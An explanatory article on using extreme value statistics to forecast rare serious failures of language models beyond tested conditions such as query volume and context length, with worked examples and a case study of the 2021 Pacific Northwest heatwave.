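# Forecasting rare AI failures under untested conditions: more queries, longer contexts, new tools and larger models

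## Two kinds of extrapolation: rarer failures and untested conditions

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually runs it on a set of test queries and counts the serious failures, such as answers that help someone build a weapon. This gives a failure rate under the test conditions. After release, the model answers far more queries than the developer tried, often under conditions the test left out, such as longer inputs, new tools or a later version of the model. Forecasting rare failures means using the test data to estimate how often the model will fail in that wider use. Most of the methods come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers use to estimate floods and losses larger than any on record.

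A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries, none longer than 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), see no serious failure, and plan to release it for a billion queries at up to a million tokens each. Such figures are ordinary. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of research at the AI company Anthropic, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. In October 2026 OpenAI raised the default context length of its GPT-6.1 Sol model in two products from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens, with a maximum of one million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Two months later Subquadratic announced a model with a four-million-token context window in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

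Extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion has little in common statistically with extrapolating from a context of 64,000 tokens to one of a million, even though both multiply a number.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the model fails on a fraction $p$ of queries and the test runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and using $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, gives

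$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They said it was valid for $n$ above 30.

For the developer's 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3 percent, a rate that would produce three million failures over a billion queries. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion queries, the developer would need about three billion clean runs. Very low rates still matter at this scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day produces an average of one harmful output a day.

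A clean result is also weak evidence against failure rates well below the bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 95 percent of the time. The $n$ in the formula is the number of independent runs, and test sets often have fewer of these than prompts because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a template, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample size to about 29 percent of the number of prompts. The developer's bound would then be closer to 1 percent than 0.3 percent, although Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula is only a first approximation.

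The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the runs. If 50 of the 1,000 queries were close to 64,000 tokens long, the bound for that length alone is 3/50, or 6 percent. None were a million tokens long, so $n$ is zero for that length and the rule gives no bound.

### Scores, thresholds and the shape of the tail

A test with no failures still provides information if the developer gives each run a failure score instead of marking it pass or fail. A failure score is a number that measures how bad a single response or query is, or how close it is to a failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a game in which the model must keep a password secret, and scores each prompt by a transform of the probability that the model's next token is the password. Every prompt gets a score, including those on which the model would almost never leak the password.

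The developer then picks a high threshold $u$. The part of the score distribution above $u$ is the tail, and the probability that a score $S$ passes $u$ is the exceedance rate, written $\rho$. A serious failure corresponds to some level higher still, perhaps one that no test query reached. The standard model for how far scores run past the threshold is the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

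At $\xi = 0$ the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The probability is zero wherever the bracket is negative. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives the probability that a random query scores above $u + y$.

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an exceedance, so doubling it doubles every distance above the threshold. The shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each tenfold drop in probability corresponds to the same increase in score, about $2.3\sigma$. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each further tenfold drop corresponds to a larger increase than the one before. When $\xi$ is negative, no query can score above $u + \sigma/|\xi|$.

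The sign matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test scores pass the threshold, so $\rho = 0.05$. Suppose also that the scale is 1 and a serious failure means a score 10 units above the threshold.

| Shape | Tail | Failure probability per query | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | heavy | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 206,000 |
| 0 | exponential | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 2,300 |
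| −0.2 | ends 5 units above the threshold | 0 | none |

Fifty exceedances are too few to reliably distinguish these rows. In all three cases, the highest would typically lie between 3 and 6 units above the threshold. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape is about 0.14, so if the fitted value is zero, 0.2 and −0.2 are both still plausible. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) calls the shape, or extreme value index, the hardest tail feature to estimate.

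### Extrapolating in rarity

Extrapolating in rarity means reading the fitted curve beyond the highest observed score, with everything else unchanged. A theorem supports this kind of extrapolation. Under mild regularity conditions on the tail, the rescaled distribution of exceedances approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) notes that no other non-degenerate limit is possible. The theorem does for tails what the central limit theorem does for averages. It lets a statistician model the far tail with a two-parameter family without knowing the rest of the distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) states that a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the regularity conditions.

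Even here, the scores must be independent draws from one distribution for the theorem to apply. The theorem also describes the limit as the threshold rises, but a developer with 1,000 scores uses a finite threshold, perhaps the 95th percentile, where the approximation may still be poor. Raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer scores to fit.

A rare type of query can make the forecast too low without violating the theorem. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual and effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none, while a billion queries contain about 100,000. Those queries make up the far end of the true tail, but the fitted tail describes only the others. Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots,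 and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasting method, which Anthropic's researchers developed, extends a straight line through the highest test scores. Its forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example that Schwarzer and Niekum chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

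Going from a thousand queries to a billion is extrapolation in rarity as long as all the queries come from the same distribution. The exceedance rate, scale and shape stay the same, and the point of interest moves further along the same curve, from the score that one query in a thousand exceeds to the score that one in a billion exceeds. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the query volume times the failure rate, a first approximation for independent queries under fixed operating conditions.

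That condition on the distribution often does not hold. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries, on a measure based on word frequencies. The sample covers ordinary use, so it does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query with no hostile intent can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In the password game, when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two query distributions can be very close by the usual measures of distance, yet have tails that differ by an arbitrarily large amount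 when the number of queries is large enough. A developer who expects different users, or users who learn which tricks work, therefore faces new conditions even if the plan changes only the number of queries.

### Extrapolating in conditions

A covariate is a measured condition on which the tail may depend, such as context length or the number of parameters in the model. Write $x$ for its value. The tail at that value is

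$$P(S > u + y \mid x) = \rho(x)\left(1 + \frac{\xi(x)\, y}{\sigma(x)}\right)^{-1/\xi(x)}.$$

The limit theorem applies at each $x$ separately. It justifies the form of the expression at 64,000 tokens and at a million, provided the tail is regular at each length, but it does not restrict how $\rho(x)$, $\sigma(x)$ and $\xi(x)$ change between them. Estimating the tail at a value of $x$ with no measurements is extrapolation in conditions, and it requires a trend in these parameters that extreme value theory does not provide.

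The statistical literature treats the limit theorem and the effect of covariates separately. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) attributes the theorem to James Pickands, who proved it in 1975 for independent and identically distributed data, and the version with covariates to Anthony Davison and Richard Smith, who proposed it as a model in 1990. *Nonstationary POT modelling of air pollution concentrations* (2016), a study of traffic, weather and pollution, explicitly assumes that the shape, the logarithm of the scale and the log-odds of an exceedance are linear in the covariates. In *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes*, the covariates instead multiply the far tail by a factor and leave the shape unchanged. Either model may fit a given data set well, but neither follows from the theorem.

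Context length, model size and tools are all conditions because changing any of them can change how the model responds to the same request. A question asked after 900,000 tokens of earlier work may get a different answer from the same question asked with no earlier context. A larger model has its own distribution of scores on every query. A new tool can allow actions that were impossible in earlier runs. For example, a model without permission to delete files could not have deleted any, however many queries the developer tried.

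A stable average doesn't show that extreme failures are staying rare. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* observes that a climate variable can change how often extreme downpours occur without changing typical rainfall. Similarly, an average failure score could stay flat from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens while the tail of the distribution grows throughout that range.

Engelke and colleagues similarly distinguish extreme responses from extreme predictors, but the extreme predictors in their review are a somewhat easier case than the developer's. They treat unusually large values of the predictor as rare draws from the distribution that produced the data. A developer would be in that position after testing a random sample of real traffic, with long contexts in their natural proportion. A single tail could then describe the whole mixture. A test capped at 64,000 tokens, however, excludes longer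 contexts by design.

### Why other conditions set no bound on a new one

Extrapolation is difficult in general because, as Engelke and colleagues write, "there is no information in regions without data". In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) state more formally that the data do not determine a conditional average or quantile outside the range of the observed covariate, and that extrapolation is impossible without added assumptions.

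Kaur argues that a clean test result alone puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails on every query in some region and on no others. That region could be so rare in the test distribution that the test almost surely misses it, yet contain nearly all the queries sent after release. The model would then almost surely pass the test but fail on nearly every query in deployment, and the test result can't rule this case out.

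One might object that real failure rates do not jump from nothing to everything. They need not. Let the failure rate at a context of $L$ tokens be

$$p(L) = \frac{r}{1 + (250{,}000/L)^{10}},$$

where $r$ is any number between 0 and 1. This curve is smooth and never falls as contexts grow. At 64,000 tokens it is at most 1.2 failures per million queries, so 1,000 queries at or below that length would show no failure with a probability of at least 99.8 percent. At a million tokens the rate is $r$, to within one part in a million. The developer's data fit $r = 0$ and $r = 1$ about equally well. Running a billion more queries at 64,000 tokens would rule out this particular curve for most values of $r$, but a larger exponent produces another that passes the longer test and ends at the same place.

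The practical effect depends on the share of long queries. Suppose 1 percent of the billion queries exceed 64,000 tokens. If the other 990 million resemble the tested ones, the rule of three gives a range of zero to about three million failures among them, which graded scores may narrow. The ten million long queries could produce between zero and ten million failures. To narrow that range, the developer must either run the model at longer contexts or defend an assumption about how the tail changes with length.

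## Fitting a trend in the tail and extending it

To forecast failures at a context length that nobody has tested, a developer must decide how the exceedance rate, the scale and the shape change with length. The usual choice gives simple trends to the exceedance rate and the scale and holds the shape constant:

$$\ln\frac{\rho(x)}{1-\rho(x)} = a + bx, \qquad \ln\sigma(x) = c + dx, \qquad \xi(x) = \xi.$$

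The five fitted numbers $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $\xi$ then describe the tail at every value of $x$, tested or untested. The assumed relation between a tail parameter and the covariate is called a link function. A log-odds link keeps the exceedance rate between 0 and 1 at any $x$, and a log link keeps the scale positive. Neither link is evidence that the trend continues beyond the tested values.

The developer also has to decide what $x$ is. If $x$ is the logarithm of context length, each doubling of the length multiplies the scale by a fixed factor. If $x$ is the length itself, each additional 8,000 tokens multiplies the scale by a fixed factor. The two trends can look similar over the tested lengths and diverge widely beyond them.

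Engelke and colleagues list additive models, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks among the more flexible ways to let the scale and shape vary with predictors. These methods can fit a curved relation inside the tested range, but their predictions outside it are arbitrary. For instance, a random forest fitted to contexts of up to 64,000 tokens would predict the same tail for a context of 256,000 tokens as for the longest contexts in its data, which amounts to assuming that length stops mattering at 64,000 tokens.

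### From the fit to a forecast

Suppose the developer has graded scores at 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k tokens (k for thousand) and wants a forecast at 256k. Let $x$ be the number of doublings above 8k, so $x$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the tested lengths and 5 at the target.

The developer first picks one threshold for all four lengths, high enough that only a few percent of scores pass it and low enough to leave several dozen exceedances at each length. The developer then estimates $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression of "passed or not" on $x$, and estimates $c$, $d$ and $\xi$ together by maximum likelihood from the distances above the threshold. To check the fit, the developer tests whether the rescaled distances $\frac{1}{\xi}\ln(1 + \xi y/\sigma(x))$ follow a standard exponential distribution at each length separately, as they should if the fit is right. A mismatch at 64k alone would suggest that the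 trend is already bending. Finally, the developer substitutes $x = 5$ in the trends and puts the resulting exceedance rate, scale and shape into the tail formula.

Suppose the fit gives log-odds of $-3.5 + 0.2x$, a log scale of $0.1x$ and a shape of zero, and a serious failure means a score 10 units above the threshold.

| Context length | Exceedance rate | Scale | Serious failures per million queries |
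|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 2.9% | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| 64k | 5.2% | 1.35 | 32 |
| 256k (forecast) | 7.6% | 1.65 | 176 |

From 8k to 256k, the exceedance rate rises by a factor of 2.6 and the failure rate by a factor of about 130. Most of the increase in the failure rate comes from the scale, which grows by only 65 percent but is in the exponent. The forecast is therefore sensitive to $d$, and changing $d$ from 0.10 to 0.15 nearly quadruples it. That change is less than one standard error, which is about 0.06 with 50 exceedances at each tested length.

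The same fit can answer the reverse question, which is how bad a one-in-a-million query would be. The score that a query exceeds with probability $p$ is

$$u + \frac{\sigma(x)}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\rho(x)}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

or $u + \sigma(x)\ln(\rho(x)/p)$ when the shape is zero. In the example, the one-in-a-million score lies 10.3 units above the threshold at 8k and 18.5 units above it at 256k.

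### Two curves through the same failures

Suppose the developer has no graded scores and can only count failures in 100,000 queries at each of the four lengths. The failure rate might follow a power law, doubling whenever the length doubles, or an exponential, multiplying by about 1.35 with every extra 8,000 tokens. Both curves in the table start at one expected failure and reach eight at 64k.

| Context length | Expected failures per 100,000 runs, power law | Expected failures per 100,000 runs, exponential |
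|---|---|---|
| 8k | 1 | 1 |
| 16k | 2 | 1.35 |
| 32k | 4 | 2.4 |
| 64k | 8 | 8 |
| 256k (forecast) | 32 (0.03%) | about 10,000 (10%) |

The power-law and exponential forecasts differ by a factor of about 300, and 400,000 runs are too few to choose between them. Even at 32k, where the curves are furthest apart, four or more failures would occur 57 percent of the time under the power law and 23 percent of the time under the exponential.

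The developer has only one set of counts and fits both curves to it, which makes the two even harder to separate. Suppose the counts are exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8, which fit the power law perfectly. The best-fitting exponential then has expected counts of 1.5, 1.9, 3.2 and 8.4, and the observed counts are only 1.24 times as probable under the power law as under the exponential. Yet this exponential predicts a failure rate of 2.9 percent at 256k, about 90 times the power-law forecast. For the likelihoods to differ by a factor of 20, the developer would need about 1.4 million runs at each length, with the counts growing in proportion. By contrast, if the developer can test at 256k, a hundred runs there would produce an average of 0.03 failures under the power law and about three under the refitted exponential.

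The choice between length and its logarithm as the predictor affects the forecast much more here than the choice between the logarithm and the log-odds of the failure rate. An exponential with no ceiling passes 100 percent near 318,000 tokens. Using log-odds keeps the forecast below 100 percent, but lowers it at 256k tokens only from 10 percent to 9.

### How the error grows with distance

Any fitted line becomes less certain away from the middle of its data, because a small error in the slope accumulates with distance. For an evenly weighted straight-line fit to $n$ tested values $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the standard error of the line at a new value $x^*$ is proportional to

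$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}.$$

With $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, the mean is 1.5 and the sum in the denominator is 5. The expression equals 0.5 at the center and 1.64 at 256k, so the standard error at 256k is about 3.3 times that at the center. At 1,024k it is 5 times that at the center. These errors are in the logarithm or log-odds of the failure rate, so they become multiplicative errors in the rate itself.

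For the failure counts 1, 2, 4 and 8, a power-law fit that weights each length by its number of failures gives a 95 percent interval at 256k of roughly 0.007 to 0.15 percent. The upper end is more than 20 times the lower end, but the interval assumes that the power law is the right curve. The exponential fitted to the same counts gives 2.9 percent, almost 20 times the upper end.

The interval leaves out this possibility because its calculation assumes the power law. It measures how much the forecast would vary if the power law were true and the developer repeated the runs. Ten times as many runs, with failures in the same proportions, would shrink the margin from a factor of 4.8 either way to a factor of 1.6, but an exponential would still be possible, and its forecast would still fall outside the interval.

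Even the factor of 3.3 depends on measuring length on a logarithmic scale, where 256k is two doublings past the longest test. In raw tokens, the gap between 64k and 256k is more than three times as wide as the whole tested range, and the standard error of an evenly weighted fit is 10.6 times as large at 256k as at the center. A developer who fits only the power law therefore gets a narrower interval partly because of an assumption that the data hardly support. Fitting several links and reporting the spread of forecasts is better, although the spread covers only the curves the developer thought to try. Narrowing that spread requires either a structural assumption about how failures change with length or data from the new length.

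### Why the shape usually stays constant

The shape parameter has little effect on the estimated probability of the scores a developer observes, but a large effect on that of the much higher scores that cause concern. If the tail is exponential with a scale of 1, raising the shape from 0 to 0.1 increases the probability of exceeding the threshold by at least one unit by 5 percent, while raising the log scale by 0.1 increases it by 10 percent. Ten units above the threshold, the same changes multiply the probability by about 21 for the shape and 2.6 for the scale. For small changes, the effect of the log scale on the logarithm of the tail probability grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effect of the shape grows with the square of that distance.

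Most of the information about the shape therefore comes from the few highest scores, and estimating a trend in the shape means comparing those few scores across lengths. With 50 exceedances at each of the four lengths and a shape near zero, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07 if it is held constant across lengths. If the shape has its own linear trend in $x$, its standard error at 256k is about 0.23.

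In the earlier example, with the other parameters fixed at their estimates, the forecast failure probability at 256k ranges from 1 in 7.5 million to 1 in 1,100 if the shape is held constant. If the shape is allowed to have a trend, it ranges from zero to 1 in 240. The second range is so wide that the forecast is nearly useless, which is a practical reason to hold the shape constant but not evidence that it is constant. If longer contexts make the tail heavier, fitting a constant shape will attribute some of that change to the scale and extend the wrong trend.

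### The upper-limit problem

A negative shape puts an upper limit on the scores, so the forecast probability of any score beyond the limit is zero, however many queries the developer plans for. The limit also moves with the covariate. If the scale trend is the same as in the example but the shape is −0.2, the limit is 5 units above the threshold at 8k tokens and 8.2 at 256k, and it reaches the serious-failure level of 10 only near 976,000 tokens. Under this fit, serious failures are impossible below that length and possible above it, although the developer observed nothing to suggest such a boundary.

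Sampling error alone can produce a false limit. If the true tail is exponential with a scale of 1 and the developer has 50 exceedances, roughly one fit in five puts the limit less than 10 units above the threshold. The data used in the fit cannot reveal the mistake, because an estimated limit always lies above the largest observation used to estimate it, as Risser (2024) points out in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*.

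A failure score equal to a probability cannot exceed 1, and a developer who uses one should build that limit into the analysis. But a limit inferred only from the curvature of a few dozen scores is dangerous. One remedy is to change the distribution. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, modified a standard extreme value model so that a negative shape parameter no longer produces a hard upper limit, and got better forecasts of extreme heat and sea level from past data.

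### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

Climate scientists use the same kind of model to estimate how warming has changed the odds of extreme weather. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) describes extreme value models with covariates such as global temperature as one of the two dominant approaches. In late June 2021, a heatwave in the northwestern United States and western Canada was far hotter than such a model allowed.

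Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year. They fitted these yearly maxima with a generalized extreme value distribution, the counterpart of the generalized Pareto distribution for yearly maxima. It has the same shape parameter, a scale parameter, and a location parameter that sets where typical yearly maxima fall. They let the location shift in proportion to global mean temperature and held the scale and shape constant.

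The model fit the years through 2020 very well. Its location parameter rose about twice as fast as global temperature, in line with the faster warming of continents in summer. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the upper limit for 2021 at 35.5 °C, with a two-standard-error margin of 1.3 °C. The previous record was 34.0 °C. In 2021 the average over the area reached 39.7 °C, exceeding the limit by 4.2 °C, more than three times the margin. "Our standard methods of evaluation didn't work," Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, a member of the team, said in E&E News' *Heat wave 'virtually impossible' without climate change*.

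Global temperature in 2021 was close to its level in the years just before, so the forecast required little extrapolation in the covariate. It failed mostly because it extrapolated to rarer events, using a trend that had fitted 70 years of data. A forecast from 64k to 256k tokens relies on its trend much more than the forecast from 2020 to 2021 did.

Philip and colleagues tried three ways of handling the 2021 value and got very different return periods (the average time between events at least as hot).

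| Treatment of the 2021 value | Shape | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | about −0.4 | infinite |
| Left out, but only fits with a limit above 39.7 °C allowed | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| Included | between −0.5 and 0 | about 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

Requiring the limit to lie above 39.7 °C made the fit to the earlier years noticeably worse. Philip and colleagues found none of the three approaches satisfactory. They used the last one, but warned that it assumes the heatwave came from the same population as earlier heatwaves.

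### Bad luck, a short record or a different mechanism

Philip and colleagues considered two explanations for the heatwave. It could have been a very unlikely event from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves. Alternatively, interactions absent from those heatwaves could have amplified it, in which case it came from a different population and the fitted trend did not apply.

As evidence for chance, they noted that the heat covered about 1.5 percent of the world's land, so there are about 60 regions of that size. An event that comes once in 1,000 years in any one of them would occur somewhere about every 15 years. The argument is partly circular, since the 1,000-year figure comes from the fit that included the event, but it does show that a record can be very rare in any one place and still be unsurprising when many places are counted. The choice of region can't fully explain the event,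 however, because *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves* (2023) used regions drawn up in advance and still found the 2021 temperature in Alberta beyond the plausible range of the fitted distribution.

The statistical method itself tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when the record is short. In *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) pooled large sets of simulated histories from climate models to find the true 100-year temperature. They then fitted the usual model to 71 years from one history at a time, treating those years as the whole record. In *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events* (2023), they report that estimates of the shape parameter from short records were systematically too low, which made rare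 heat look rarer than it was. Some simulated heatwaves had an estimated probability of zero based on the preceding record. Bayesian estimation removed part of the bias. The same bias in a forecast of AI failures would make an untested condition look safer than it is.

Other critics blamed fitting each place separately. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, fitted four models to data through 2020 from 438 weather stations. When they fitted each station alone with greenhouse gases as the only covariate, the 2021 temperatures exceeded the estimated limit at 38 percent of stations. Adding drought, urbanization and a Pacific climate cycle reduced this to 28 percent. Requiring nearby stations to have similar parameters reduced it to 10.3 percent. Also accounting for a single heatwave hitting many stations at once reduced it to 3.4 percent.

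Zhang and colleagues kept the 2021 data out of the fits, but they built the models after the heatwave, knowing what the models had to explain. Requiring a high upper limit is also a weak test, because a model with no upper limit would pass everywhere, even if its probabilities were badly wrong.

Risser repeated the comparison worldwide, withholding about 1,540 extreme temperatures from the records of 7,992 stations. In 16.2 percent of cases, the single-station model with only a greenhouse-gas trend gave at least a 90 percent probability that its estimated upper limit was above the withheld temperature. Adding covariates without sharing information between stations lowered this share to 11.8 percent, and using the full spatial model raised it to 85.7 percent. The test was harder than an ordinary forecast, since removing the most extreme values makes the remaining tail look shorter.

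Risser's comparison also shows that a model can fit well and still extrapolate badly. All four models passed the standard graphical check of fit. A widely used score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity ranked the simple single-station model best, yet that model gave the worst predictions for the withheld extremes. A developer who chooses between link functions by their fit at 8k to 64k could likewise pick one that extrapolates badly. Pooling scores from related sets of queries, as the spatial models pool stations, may give a steadier estimate of the tail's shape, provided the sets have similar tails.

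Even the sign of the shape parameter is disputed. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to temperatures in Portland and found a heavy tail (a positive shape parameter), with a return period of 300 to 1,000 years for the 2021 temperature. By this estimate, the heatwave was rare but possible.

When a surprising event prompts a study, including it in an ordinary fit makes such events look too common, and leaving it out makes them look too rare. *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) treats the event as a stopping rule, because it determines when the data end, and adjusts the likelihood to account for that rule. A team that tests a language model until the first serious failure and then estimates the failure rate faces the same bias.

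All of these corrections assume that the 2021 heatwave and the earlier ones had the same causes. Miralles and Davison keep that assumption "rather gingerly", and there is evidence against it. *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* reported temperatures far above the limits estimated from past data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same paper found that adding the 2021 values made the fit fail a standard test at many stations, which suggests a different underlying distribution. But the record is so short that a single extreme draw from a heavier tail might produce the same result.

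In *2021 North American heatwave amplified by climate change-driven nonlinear interactions*, Bartusek, Kornhuber and Ting (2022) looked for the mechanism behind the heatwave. They used data from 1979 to 2020 to fit straight-line relations that predict regional temperature from soil moisture and air pressure high in the atmosphere, both of which reached record levels in 2021. These relations accounted for about 7 °C of the 10 °C by which the region was hotter than normal. The researchers attribute the remaining 3 °C to interactions between the drivers, probably including dry soil that heated the air, which dried the soil further. In a climate model, letting soil moisture respond to the weather made a June as extreme as 2021's about 400 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.03 to four million times.

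If an interaction of this kind caused the gap, a longer record of ordinary summers might not have revealed it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a long context and a new tool that cause failures only in combination. Physics-based models performed better on the heatwave. *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (2024) found that operational weather prediction systems could simulate it in detail, and used them to estimate that human influence had made it at least 8 times as likely, with a range of 2 to 50.

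## Assumptions that allow a trend to be extended

The laws of physics constrained the weather models that reproduced the 2021 heatwave, even beyond the range of recorded temperatures. A developer with failure scores for contexts up to 64,000 tokens has no comparable laws to constrain a forecast for longer ones, and more runs at the tested lengths cannot make up for that. *Position* (2026) proves that if two mechanisms produce the same distribution of test data but differ at the untested condition, any forecasting rule is wrong at least half the time under one of them, whatever the sample size.

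The developer therefore has to rule out one of the mechanisms by assumption. A link function does this by fixing a formula for the whole range. Pfister and Bühlmann describe two alternatives. The developer can restrict how the function behaves without fixing a formula, or assume something about the mechanism that generated the data.

### Bounds from the steepest tested slope

Pfister and Bühlmann's own assumption is that a function behaves no more extremely outside the tested range than inside it. In the simplest version, this limits the slope. Let $f(x)$ be the quantity to forecast, such as the logarithm of the failure rate, and suppose its slope stays between $m$ and $M$ over the tested range. If the same limits hold further out, then at a distance $d$ beyond the longest tested length $x_0$,

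$$f(x_0) + m\,d \;\le\; f(x_0 + d) \;\le\; f(x_0) + M\,d.$$

Suppose the failure rate is 0.008 percent at 64k tokens and its slope on log-log axes is between 0 and 2, so that doubling the context length multiplies the rate by between 1 and 4. A context of 1,024k tokens is 16 times as long, so the rate there is between 0.008 percent and $16^2 \times 0.008$ percent, or about 2 percent. Over ten million queries of that length, the expected number of failures is between 800 and about 205,000.

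The assumption gives this range but no best estimate within it. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, for a conditional mean, the midpoint of the bounds has the smallest worst-case squared error. Here the midpoint on a log scale is 0.13 percent, which could be wrong by up to a factor of 16 in either direction.

A forecaster can instead limit the second derivative, which lets the slope keep changing, but no faster than it did inside the tested range. If the slope is 1 at 64k and changes by between −0.1 and 0.3 per doubling, the rate at 1,024k lies between 0.07 and 0.7 percent. These bounds are narrower, but curvature is harder to estimate than slope, and the gap between the bounds on a log scale grows with the square of the number of doublings.

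Even the slopes are hard to estimate when failures are rare. With four failures in 100,000 runs at 32k and eight in 100,000 at 64k, the estimated slope is 1 with a standard error of about 0.9, so the true slope could easily be zero or 2.5.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier example, a power law and an exponential both fitted the failure counts up to 64k. On log-log axes, the exponential's slope is proportional to length, so it rises from 0.3 at 8k to 2.4 at 64k and 9.5 at 256k. A developer who extrapolated using the slopes between 8k and 64k would put the failure rate at 256k between 0.012 and 0.22 percent, while the exponential reaches 10 percent. If the developer instead plots the logarithm of the rate against raw length, the exponential is a straight line and satisfies the assumption, but the power law violates it because its slope keeps falling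 beyond the tested range.

Pfister and Bühlmann tried the method on two data sets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown and the age of abalone from their size and weight. They divided the trees into eight groups by crown area and the abalone into eight by length, and predicted each group from the other seven. Standard 80 percent prediction intervals covered too few of the held-out values in some groups. Using the derivative bounds to widen the intervals avoided this but made them somewhat too wide. The result is encouraging, but in each data set only the smallest and largest groups required a forecast beyond the range of the data. The other six had data on both sides. Pfister and Bühlmann call the condition "uncheckable".

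The method also needs a covariate whose slope can be estimated. It can include a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the model has a web browser, only if the data cover both values.

### Noise added to the predictor

Most regression models add noise to the output, $Y = g(X) + \eta$. Scores measured at 64k then scatter around $g$ at 64k, and the scatter carries no information about $g$ at any longer length. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, add the noise to the predictor instead:

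$$Y = g(X + \eta).$$

For a language model, $\eta$ could represent how much harder or easier a query is than its length suggests. Some queries of length 64k would then behave like typical 128k queries, and their scores would reveal part of $g$ beyond the longest length tested.

With a single covariate, a short argument shows why this determines the function outside the data. Suppose $g$ is increasing, and the noise has a median of zero and the same distribution at every length. Write $\eta_\alpha$ for the noise value that a fraction $\alpha$ of queries fall below. The corresponding quantile of the score at length $x$ is

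$$q_\alpha(x) = g(x + \eta_\alpha) = q_{0.5}(x + \eta_\alpha),$$

because the median score at any length is $g$ itself. Every quantile curve is therefore the median curve shifted sideways, and the developer can measure the shift inside the tested range. Suppose the 90th percentile at 16k equals the median at 32k, and the 90th percentile at 32k equals the median at 64k. The shift is one doubling, so the 90th percentile at 64k is also the median at 128k, a length nobody tested.

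A regression that fits only the median ignores this information. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of the response at each value of the predictor. They tested it on air-quality measurements, training on the quarter of the data with the lowest concentrations of one pollutant and predicting a second pollutant at higher concentrations of the first. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range and then drifted moderately. Ordinary regression with the same network designs gave widely scattered predictions as soon as it left that range.

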